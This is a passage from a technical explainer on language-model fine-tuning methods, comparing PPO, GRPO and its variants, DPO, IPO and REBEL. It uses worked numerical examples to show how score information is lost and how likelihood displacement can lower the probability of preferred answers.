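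PPO's own answers become slightly off-policy after the first update on a batch. The ratio ρₜ compensates by giving more weight to tokens that have become more likely and less to tokens that have become less likely. In principle, the same correction could make answers from any model usable, but the ratio for a complete answer is the product of its token ratios. If each of 300 tokens is 2% more likely under the new policy, the product is about 380, so a few answers can dominate a batch. Richemond and colleagues cite this high variance as a reason not to use the correction on offline data. PPO corrects each token separately and clips the result. This approximation depends on the old and new policies staying close.

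### How much of the scores GRPO keeps

GRPO receives a pointwise score for every answer, but its update depends only on how the scores in a group compare with one another. It subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the overall level of the scores and the size of their differences. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 therefore give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, with 1.73 for the best answer and −0.58 for each of the others.

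The optimal policy depends on the size of the differences between scores but not on their overall level, so losing the level is harmless in principle. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the differences by 2.3 in the group with a single correct answer and by 23 in the group with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. The KL penalty isn't rescaled, so it is ten times weaker relative to the original scores in the second group. If a reward model's scores of 0.9 and 0.8 differ only through random error, GRPO trains on that error as strongly as on the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

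With three or more answers, GRPO retains the relative spacing of their scores. If four answers score 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, the second has an advantage of about +0.89. If its score drops to 0.1, its advantage is about −0.42. A ranking would lose this difference because the answer is second in both cases.

PPO keeps more of the information in the scores than GRPO does. If its critic correctly predicts the average score of each group, the best answer has an advantage of 0.75 in the group with a single correct answer and 0.075 in the group with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. PPO can also learn when every answer to a prompt gets the same score. If the critic predicted 0.5 and all the answers score 0.9, they all have positive advantages at first, whereas in GRPO they all have an advantage of zero.

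Such uniform groups are common with pass/fail rewards. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all G answers get the same score with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, this is 66% with eight answers. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of two questions, one that a model solves on its second attempt and one that it solves only on its tenth. With a fixed group of eight, the model makes more attempts than necessary on the easier question and learns nothing from the harder one.

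Bay and Yearick estimated how often this happens on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. With eight answers per problem, 44% of groups would be uniform. The figure depends on the model used to measure the solve rates, because stronger and weaker models differ in which problems they always or never solve.

### Dropping the standard deviation or the uniform groups

Two variants change how GRPO treats the spread of scores. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. DAPO keeps the division but discards groups in which all the scores are equal and samples others in their place. Every answer in the discarded groups has an advantage of zero, so they would take up space in the batch without adding any reward signal.

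For pass/fail rewards, Bay and Yearick derive the exact effect of each choice, setting aside clipping and the KL penalty. If k of G answers are correct, the GRPO update for the prompt is

√(k(G − k))/G × (average gradient of the correct answers − average gradient of the incorrect answers)

where each gradient is that of an answer's log probability. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO has the same difference of averages but multiplies it by the square of the standard deviation. In a group of eight with one correct answer, the GRPO factor is 66% of its value for an even split, whereas the Dr. GRPO factor is only 44%. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to problems that the policy rarely or almost always solves.

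This changes what training maximises. Averaged over many groups, Dr. GRPO raises the success rate p. With large groups, GRPO raises 2 arcsin √p, so a small gain on a problem solved 5% of the time counts about 2.3 times as much as the same gain on one solved half the time. Dr. GRPO's developers regarded this as a bias and removed it. But in a simulation with 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved success on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Each prompt had its own adjustable success rate, so the simulation couldn't capture how learning one problem helps a real model with another. Which weighting is better depends partly on whether the aim is a higher average score or progress on hard problems.

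Their paper's title describes the three methods as operations on one number, but this is only part of what the variants do. Dr. GRPO also addresses how long and short answers are weighted, and DAPO includes several other engineering changes.

### GRPO with two answers per prompt

GRPO looks much like DPO because it compares correct answers with incorrect ones. *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for pass/fail rewards, maximising the GRPO objective is equivalent to minimising a contrastive loss, meaning one whose gradient raises the probability of a set of positive examples and lowers that of a set of negative ones. DPO's loss is also contrastive, with one positive and one negative example.

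*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) likewise rewrites GRPO as a comparison across every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer in the group. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, without clipping, GRPO and DPO both change the policy by a weighted sum of the same quantity, the gradient of a better answer's log probability minus that of a worse one. The two methods differ only in the weights, which are all positive.

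GRPO and DPO weight pairs differently, so the theorem doesn't imply that they would reach the same policy, even on the same answers. GRPO gives every correct–incorrect pair in a group the same weight, which depends on how many answers were correct, while DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows. If GRPO used two answers per prompt and DPO used the same fresh pair with the current policy as its reference, every DPO margin would be zero and the two methods would make the same update, up to a constant factor.

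With two answers per problem, GRPO gives the better answer an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, or gives both zero if their scores are equal. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give the same advantages as 1 and 0. Two-answer GRPO therefore uses exactly the information in a preference pair, namely which answer was better. With pass/fail scores, dividing by the standard deviation also no longer favours hard problems, because every pair with one correct answer has a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the update is then proportional to Dr. GRPO's.

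Wu and colleagues compared training with groups of two and sixteen answers on mathematics problems. They trained three models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on two training sets, in five model and dataset pairings, and tested each trained model on five benchmarks. Compared with groups of sixteen, training with groups of two used 150,000 generated answers instead of 1.2 million, took 21% of the time, and reached 98.1% of the average performance.

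The results differed by model size. In mean accuracy over 32 attempts, the sixteen-answer version scored higher in all 15 comparisons on the 1.5-billion-parameter models, mostly by less than three percentage points, while the two-answer version scored higher in six of ten comparisons on the 7-billion-parameter model. The largest gap was in the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. By this measure, one of the smaller models scored 46.8% on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, after training with two answers and 56.4% after training with sixteen.

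Wu and colleagues argue that small groups work because comparing answers reduces noise. The gradients of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt often share a component, and subtracting one from the other removes it. If the two gradients have equal variance, plain subtraction reduces the variance only when their correlation is above 0.5. Wu and colleagues also keep the total number of answers in a batch constant, so smaller groups mean more prompts per update.

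For hard problems, they prove that many small groups are at least as likely to find a correct answer as one large group if the total number of attempts is the same and the policy doesn't get worse during training. Their main experiment doesn't meet the first condition, because the two-answer version made only an eighth as many attempts.

Other experiments suggest that the best group size depends on whether problems or computation are limited. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), the training objective fluctuated more with two answers per prompt than with four or eight. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on models with 7 billion parameters. Models trained with the largest groups learned most from a given number of problems, but smaller groups used limited computation more efficiently.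 This is compatible with the savings that Wu and colleagues measured. Their proof does not cover graded rewards, which they leave to future work.

### Comparison with the policy's current average

Even if GRPO also learns from comparisons, it makes them differently from offline DPO. A reward model or a check scores each answer on its own, and the training code then compares that score with an estimate of how well the current policy does on the prompt. PPO gets this estimate from its critic, so it can learn from one answer per prompt. GRPO computes it from the scores of a group of answers to the same prompt, which makes the estimate very rough when the group has only two answers.

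This standard rises as the policy improves. Suppose a program passes 60% of its tests. PPO and GRPO make it more likely when the policy's programs pass 40% on average, but less likely once the average reaches 80%. An offline preference dataset might pair the same program, as the chosen answer, with one that passed 20%. DPO would keep favouring it over the weaker program, though with less and less weight, even after the policy had learned to write better ones.

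## What is lost when scores are turned into pairs

To use DPO with a test suite, a developer usually generates several programs for each problem, runs the tests, and pairs a program that passed more with one that passed fewer. The table shows what DPO and REBEL each receive from three such pairs.

| Pass rates of the two programs | Label for DPO | Reward difference for REBEL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.90 | First is better | 0.05 |
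| 0.95 and 0.05 | First is better | 0.90 |
| 0.10 and 0.05 | First is better | 0.05 |

DPO gets the same label in all three cases. REBEL keeps the size of the gap, so it distinguishes the pair scored 0.95 and 0.05 from the other two. But it gets the same number for two nearly correct programs as for two nearly useless ones, because subtracting one score from the other removes the information about how high the two scores were.

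### The size of the gap

Suppose two programs have pass rates of 0.95 and 0.90. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better program over the worse one by e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the pass rates are 0.95 and 0.05, the factor is e^9, or about 8,100. REBEL trains the policy towards these factors. DPO uses the same loss function for both pairs because the label records only which program is better, so nothing in the label limits the first factor to 1.65.

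How often human raters disagree about two responses indicates how large the difference in quality is, but a deterministic test suite produces the same label every time. A program that passes 95% of the tests always beats one that passes 90%, so a hundred labels for that pair contain no more information than one. The developer could make the labels reflect the size of the difference by drawing them at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which are 51% for a score difference of 0.05 and 71% for a difference of 0.90. But this requires the scores, which REBEL can use directly.

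### The level of the scores

The absolute level of the scores matters because a dataset contains only a few of the possible answers to each prompt. Matrenok and colleagues point out that both answers in a pair may be better than what the model currently produces, or both may be worse, yet a relative loss raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other.

Suppose that 98% of a model's programs for a problem pass half the tests. The model also writes two better programs with probability 1% each, one passing 95% of the tests and the other 90%. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would raise their probabilities to 37.1% and 22.5%. If REBEL trains only on these two programs, in a simple model with one adjustable logit per program, its loss reaches zero when their probabilities are 1.28% and 0.78%. The program that passes 90% of the tests therefore becomes less likely, although the optimal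 policy would make it more than twenty times as likely.

If the two rare programs pass 10% and 5% of the tests instead, REBEL ends with the same probabilities, 1.28% and 0.78%. The optimal policy would reduce both to below 0.02%. DPO moves the probabilities in the same directions as REBEL in both cases, but has no target at which to stop.

Adding pairs that compare each rare program with an ordinary one would give REBEL the missing score differences, and the three programs' probabilities would then be fully determined. Losing the absolute scores does the most harm when the dataset has few answers like those the model now writes.

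### Why DPO's margin keeps growing, and how IPO limits it

DPO also has trouble with labels that never disagree. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider an answer that always beats another. The Bradley–Terry model gives that answer a 100% chance of winning only if its reward is infinitely higher. DPO's optimal policy therefore never produces the losing answer, whatever the value of β.

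Preference datasets often have a single label for each pair, so a pair can look unanimous even if a fifth of raters would have chosen the other answer. At β = 0.1, a margin of 3 means that the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one are e^30, or about ten trillion, times what they were under the reference model. DPO's loss would still fall if the margin grew further.

A reward model trained on the same labels has the same infinite target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that, in practice, reward models underfit such labels, so their scores stay finite and the policy stays closer to the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

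Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes the quantity that training maximises. If p is the probability that one answer beats another, RLHF and DPO in effect reward log(p/(1 − p)). Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to this reward, slightly more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. IPO rewards p itself, so an answer's reward is its average win rate against answers from the dataset, and it can't exceed 1. For a labelled pair, the loss is

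L_IPO = ( log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] − 1/(2β) )²

IPO's target is 1/(2β) because each label enters the derivation twice, with a target of 1/β in the winning order and 0 in the reverse order, and the best fit to both is their midpoint. If the difference exceeds this target, the gradient reverses and narrows it. When two answers are equally likely under the reference and one always wins, IPO gives the winner 62% of the probability at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, whereas DPO moves towards 100% at any β.

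Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this difference on toy problems with three possible answers, but didn't train any language models. When one answer won all its comparisons, DPO converged to it at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when β was large.

IPO limits the difference between the two programs' log-ratios but does not recover the size of the gap between their scores. At β = 0.1, its target for that difference is 5 whether the pass rates are 0.95 and 0.90 or 0.95 and 0.05, although targets based on the scores would be 0.5 and 9, respectively. Over many pairs, IPO does learn how often each program beats the others, but with a deterministic test those win rates depend only on the order of the scores.

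A fixed target can also leave a pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO's loss can be zero while the policy still finds the rejected answer more likely, if the reference model favoured that answer strongly enough. At β = 0.1, odds of 150 to 1 are enough, and eight extra tokens with probability 0.5 each can make an answer that much less likely. The KL penalty is supposed to preserve some of the reference model's preferences, so the wrong order isn't necessarily an error. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so both can move far from the reference together.

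### A test of whether the gap helps

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with losses that use the size of the reward gap. Its framework, RPO, trains the policy so that its margin matches a reward difference, and the mismatch can be measured in different ways. DPO is the special case in which every reward difference is infinite, and IPO is a case in which every difference is the same constant.

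Of the losses tested, RPO-bwd converts the reward difference into a preference probability and uses that as a soft label, while RPO-sqloo uses squared error. With two answers per prompt, RPO-sqloo is the REBEL loss on a fixed dataset, apart from scaling factors.

The experiment used one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, to score the training data and evaluate the results. The researchers started from fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each of 120,000 prompts, they sampled several answers from the starting model and paired the highest-scoring answer with a random one. After training, they measured how often the trained model's answer scored higher than the starting model's. The table gives these win rates on new prompts from the same source (LMSYS) and on prompts from AlpacaEval, a separate test set.

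| Loss | Uses the gap | 8B, LMSYS | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, LMSYS | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| RPO-bwd | Yes | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| RPO-sqloo | Yes | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |

Including the score gap in the loss brought no clear benefit. The 8B results are averages of three runs, and the confidence intervals for DPO and RPO-bwd overlap on both sets of prompts. DPO was slightly ahead at 70B, but each method had only one run at that size. RPO-sqloo used the same gaps as RPO-bwd and did about six to ten points worse, so the shape of the loss mattered more than whether it included the gap. Similarly, DPO beat REBEL in Matrenok and colleagues' LeetCode experiment, even though only REBEL used the difference in pass rates.

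Sun and colleagues used the scores to pick the best of several answers for each pair, so DPO's label carried more information than a comparison of two random answers would. This may have helped DPO. Score gaps could matter more in a dataset with many near-ties. Their comparison of the three losses also can't show how useful the absolute level of the scores is, because all three use only relative signals.

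### Ratings compared with preferences

A fair comparison of human ratings and preferences requires both for the same answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt on five-point scales, then chose the one they preferred and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie. The researchers removed pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, which left 7,118.

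RewardBench tests reward models on about 3,000 pairs of answers, in which the model should give the better answer a higher score. A 70-billion-parameter model trained by regression to predict helpfulness ratings reached 93.0%. A standard Bradley–Terry model of the same size, trained on preferences, reached 91.5%, which rose to 92.7% when the loss gave more weight to stronger preferences. Requiring a larger reward difference for stronger preferences instead left the score at 91.5%.

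Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the feedback matters little as long as training makes full use of it. The exact order of the methods is uncertain because the differences are small and the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model.

Preference strength made even less difference to policies trained with DPO. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, standard DPO scored 52.8%, and the two versions that used preference strength scored 52.6% and 52.9%. The confidence intervals extend about three points on either side.

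Ratings lose information too, because a five-point scale hides small differences. When two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Converting ratings into pairs cannot recover these preferences, and it leaves no label for the roughly 27% of pairs that were tied on helpfulness in the original ratings.

Training on both ratings and human preferences gave the best results. Wang and colleagues further trained the ratings-based reward model on human preferences, which raised its average over RewardBench's four categories from 93.0% to 93.7%. When they instead used pairs derived from the ratings, the average was 92.9%, no better than before the extra training. Unlike the human preferences, the derived pairs only repeated part of what the model had already learned from the ratings.

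### Reward models without a meaningful level

Training a reward model only on comparisons fixes the differences between its scores but not their absolute level. Wang and colleagues' best model was trained first on ratings and then on preferences, yet its scores for RewardBench answers still ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7. An answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Their regression models' scores typically stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. The researchers therefore recommend regression models for selecting answers above a fixed threshold, and preference-trained models only for selecting the best of several answers to the same prompt.

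An arbitrary score level can cause problems even for a method that learns from single scores. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO can produce different policies from two reward models that predict the same preferences but whose scores differ by a constant for each prompt. PPO's critic has to learn this constant, and its errors affect training. They proposed a version of PPO that uses the difference between the rewards of two answers instead.

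The gaps between such a reward model's scores are meaningful because they correspond to predicted preference probabilities. Reducing the scores to preference labels for DPO discards these probabilities, while REBEL keeps the score differences and drops only the scores' overall level, which is arbitrary.

### Preferences that no score can represent

Comparisons can also record patterns that scores cannot. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Preferences that form such a cycle are called intransitive.

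DPO can't represent the cycle either, since it relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Its best fit gives all three answers the same log-ratio. IPO doesn't assume that the labels come from underlying scores, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) lists this as one of IPO's advantages. But IPO reduces each answer to a single number, its average win rate. In this cycle all three answers win half the time, so IPO also treats them alike.

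Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues built an example with four answers in which IPO and DPO disagreed. Three answers formed a cycle, and the fourth beat each of them 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO chose the fourth answer. DPO chose one from the cycle that beat one rival 99% of the time but usually lost to the other two. The researchers attribute DPO's choice to that 99% win rate, but this can't be the whole explanation. If every pair appears equally often and the labels match the stated win rates, DPO's exact optimum ranks the answers by total wins, which also puts the fourth answer first.

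Other methods treat alignment as a game between policies and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that an online version of IPO is equivalent to one of these methods, Nash-MD. Cyclic preferences are therefore a reason to collect comparisons, but they alone don't justify choosing DPO.

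### Which rewards lose information

What the conversion discards depends on where the reward came from.

| Source of the reward | Is the gap meaningful? | Is the level meaningful? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | Yes | Yes |
| Pass/fail check | Always 1 when the results differ | Yes |
| Human ratings | Yes, in coarse steps | Yes |
| Reward model trained on ratings | Yes | Yes, if its predictions are accurate |
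| Reward model trained on comparisons | Yes, as a preference probability | No |
| Human comparisons | Only with stated strength or repeated labels | No |

Turning scores into pairs therefore discards the size of the gap between answers when the scores come from tests, ratings or regression-trained reward models, which Matrenok and colleagues note have become more common. With a pass/fail check, a pair of one correct and one incorrect answer preserves the gap exactly. But if the sampled answers to a problem all pass or all fail, DPO has no pair to learn from, even though the scores show whether the problem is easy or hard for the model.

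Human ratings are the least certain of the three. A test suite applies the same standard to every program, but one person's 3 may be another's 4. Ziegler and colleagues turned to comparisons because people struggled to give consistent scores. Averaging several ratings of each answer, as in HelpSteer2, makes the score more reliable but costs more per answer.

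## Why pair training can lower the probability of good answers

When the training data for the three-answer prompt contain only the pair A and B, many policies besides the optimal one have the required log-ratio difference of 1, so their REBEL loss is zero. The last column shows one of them, with β = 1.

| Answer | Reward | Reference policy | Optimal policy | Another policy with zero loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
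| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.784 | 0.408 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.173 | 0.090 |
| C | −1 | 0.2 | 0.042 | 0.502 |

In the last column, A's log-ratio is −0.20 and B's is −1.20, so the difference is exactly right. But A, the best answer, is less likely than under the reference, and the probability of C, the worst, has risen from 0.2 to 0.5. The average reward has dropped from 0.3 to −0.09.

A gets 82% of the probability C leaves, so A's probability falls below 0.5 whenever C's share exceeds 0.39. *C2-DPO* (2025) points out that, in general, training has two probabilities to learn but only one equation to determine them, so the chosen and rejected answers can both rise or both fall. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that the usual accuracy measure doesn't reveal this problem because it counts how often the policy has shifted towards the preferred answer relative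 to the other one, which can happen while both lose probability.

The KL penalty in the full objective would penalize a policy that raised C's probability this far, but DPO's loss never computes that probability. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the same loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the data has a reward at least as high as any inside it, every optimum of that objective gives each answer in the data at most 37% of its reference probability. The example doesn't meet this condition because C is the worst answer, but the condition is easy to meet when the data contain only two of an enormous number of possible answers. The theorem describes the optima of the different objective and doesn't show that training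 will reach them.

### How a gradient step can lower both answers

Even if a loss permits a bad solution, training may not reach it. If the model has a separate logit for each answer, gradient descent on the pair raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. Training then stops at probabilities of 0.683 for A, 0.151 for B and 0.166 for C, which improves on the reference. In a language model, however, all answers depend on the same parameters.

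Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log probabilities. DPO moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as raising the chosen answer and lowering the rejected one. But a small step changes the two log probabilities in proportion to

chosen: g_w · g_w − g_w · g_l

rejected: g_w · g_l − g_l · g_l

The dot product g_w · g_l is large when the parameter changes that make one answer more likely also make the other more likely. If it exceeds g_w · g_w, the chosen answer becomes less likely. The rejected answer's log-probability then falls even further than the chosen answer's, because the gap between them always widens unless the gradients are identical.

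A model with a single parameter can show how this happens. Suppose that raising the parameter by 1 adds 1.124 to A's logit and 2.124 to B's, and leaves C's unchanged. Training can then favour A over B only by lowering the parameter. A's probability first rises slightly, from 0.5 to 0.503, because B's logit falls faster, and then it declines. When the parameter reaches −1, the REBEL loss is zero and the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.408, 0.090 and 0.502, as in the table. If every label favours A, DPO keeps lowering the parameter, and C has 92% of the probability when the margin reaches 3.

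*ACPO* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in vision-language models, where the chosen answers' log-ratios rose briefly under DPO and then steadily declined.

Shared wording helps to explain why the gradients of real answers overlap. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may be identical up to a wrong digit and then continue in the same words. Before the digit, their gradients are the same and cancel. After it, the network still represents the two contexts similarly, so lowering a word's probability in the rejected solution also lowers it in the chosen one. The chosen solution's gradient raises that probability, but its effect can be weaker because the gradient for a token shrinks as its probability approaches one. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the fall in the chosen answer's probability to outlier tokens whose probability drops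 sharply.

### Razin and colleagues' tests of likelihood displacement

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues were among those who reported the problem in 2024, in *Smaug*. They suggested that it comes from pairs whose texts differ by only a few edits. Their remedy, DPO-Positive (DPOP), adds a penalty to the DPO loss to counter the fall in the chosen answer's probability. Other researchers blamed limited model capacity, the number of training examples or the fine-tuning before DPO.

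*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where training reduces the loss but the average log probability of the chosen answers falls. Its analysis covers any loss that depends on the difference between two log probabilities, including those of DPO, IPO and REBEL.

To rule out the more complicated explanations, they trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table gives the chosen token's probability before DPO and after its largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

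| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mostly forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |

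Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* when probability shifts to answers as good as the chosen one, as in the last row, and *catastrophic* when it shifts to much worse ones. The catastrophic cases came from pairs whose two answers had similar meanings. Results were similar for models that skipped the initial fine-tuning and for models trained with IPO.

They explain the pattern by how a language model computes logits. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the *hidden embedding*, and a token's logit is the dot product of this vector and the token's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose the token vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes". The difference is then (−1, 1), so a small step in that direction lowers the logits of "No"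 and "Never" by 2 and 4 units and raises that of "Yes" by 2. The subtraction cancels what the two negative words share, and the remaining direction happens to favour their opposite.

For longer answers, the researchers derived the CHES score. It adds up the hidden embeddings across each answer in the pair, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. This has the same form as the condition on gradients above. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, which no real network allows, so the score is useful only if its predictions hold for real networks.

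The CHES score predicted displacement in their experiments. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences over general chat answers, and trained three models on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen answers' log probability fell more in subsets with higher CHES scores and rose in the lowest-scoring subsets. Ranking the pairs by edit distance, the measure Pal and colleagues had suggested, didn't predict where displacement would occur.

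### A model trained to refuse that refused less

Razin and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. For each request, the model wrote two answers, and a judge model labelled them as refusals or not. A refusal beat any other answer, and a reward model broke ties.

Gemma and Llama already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of pairs the chosen and rejected answers were both refusals. DPO training reduced Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out requests. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

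The starting model wrote the answers in this experiment, so training on another model's writing did not cause the drop in refusals. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered refusal rates, but so did training only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal, so the pairs of refusals were not the only cause.

GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers and can have the same problem with overlapping gradients. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that correct answers often gain little probability under GRPO or lose some. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) traces the effect in tool-using models to wrong answers that resemble correct ones or to which the model gave low probability. However, GRPO keeps sampling during training, so answers that gain probability by accident can be sampled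 and scored.

### When the policy still prefers the rejected answer

Likelihood displacement concerns how probable the chosen answer is. DPO, like IPO, can also leave the pair in the wrong order. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective gives every chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. For an optimal policy π*,

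log[π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x)] = log[π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] + [r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)] / β

so the assumption fails when the reference policy favours the rejected answer by more than the last term can correct.

Suppose the reference makes the rejected answer 150 times as likely as the chosen one, the rewards differ by 0.2 and β is 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by e², about 7.4, so the rejected answer is still about 20 times as likely. DPO's loss nevertheless falls from 0.693 at the start of training to 0.598 at this policy, because it measures improvement on the reference. Yang and colleagues call policies like this, which improve on the reference but keep the wrong order, an "undesirable solution space".

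Their claim that the two methods optimise fundamentally different objectives whenever the assumption fails is too strong. They accept in their appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever answer the optimal policy prefers. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, DPO's target for this pair is the RLHF optimum, even if that optimum ranks the two answers in the wrong order. With a single label, DPO keeps increasing the margin indefinitely while RLHF stops, but this also happens with correctly ordered pairs. The assumption is better read as the condition under which *either* method produces a policy that prefers what people prefer.

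Yang and colleagues also argue that the gradient fades before DPO can correct the order of the two answers. The weight on a pair starts at 0.5 whichever answer the reference prefers. In the example, it would be 0.38 when the two answers became equally likely, so DPO could still correct the order. If the reference favoured the rejected answer by 47 units of log probability, the weight would have dropped to about 0.009 by that point. Gaps of this size are common. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of UltraFeedback prompts, the gaps had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the average correction from the rewards was 0.20.

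The assumption failed for 45.5% of these pairs. Length alone can make a chosen answer less likely, so this figure doesn't exactly measure how often the model preferred worse answers.

CPO, a constrained method, adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for favouring the chosen answer in each pair. In the loss, this subtracts a positive amount from the DPO margin, so the policy has to separate the two answers further to reach the same loss. In theory, a large enough bonus guarantees the right order at the optimum. The subtracted amount contains 1/π_ref for each whole answer, which is extremely large for several hundred tokens, so a practical version has to rescale it.

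On Arena-Hard, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons, DPO won 28.9%, and SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, won 30.0%. The 90% intervals for CPO and SimPO overlap. CPO's advantage over DPO was larger when the researchers made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% of the data. In that test, CPO scored 27.6% and DPO 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for answer length. All these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model. CPO still constrains only the difference between the two answers, so the probabilities of both can fall.

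### What a limited model adds

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines what happens to DPO when the model can't represent the optimal policy. Each setting of the model's parameters implies a set of rewards, equal to β times the model's log-ratios. If no setting implies the true rewards, DPO chooses the one whose predicted preferences best match the data. Pairs that appear more often count for more in this match, so the resulting policy depends on which comparisons the developers collected.

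In their example, three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ and assigns probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's. Almost all the comparisons in the data are between the first and third answers. At β = 1, fitting only those comparisons gives θ = 1 and probabilities of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. The probability of the second answer, which is the best one, has fallen from one third to 0.090, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.845.

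Maximising the KL-regularised objective in the same model moves θ the other way, to about −1, and gives the best answer a probability of 67%. This happens because the objective includes the rewards of all three answers, weighted by how often the policy would produce them. DPO would also move θ in this direction if most comparisons were between the first and second answers.

This failure occurs even though the example assumes unlimited correct data and an exact fit, so it doesn't depend on noisy labels, scarce data or a poor optimiser. Missing answers don't cause it either, because the reference covers all three equally. It also differs from displacement, because the first answer, which wins most of its comparisons, becomes more likely at the expense of a better one. It is harder to say how badly this affects a model with billions of parameters, because such a model has far more freedom than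 one with a single parameter, and the general analysis holds only for policies close to the reference.

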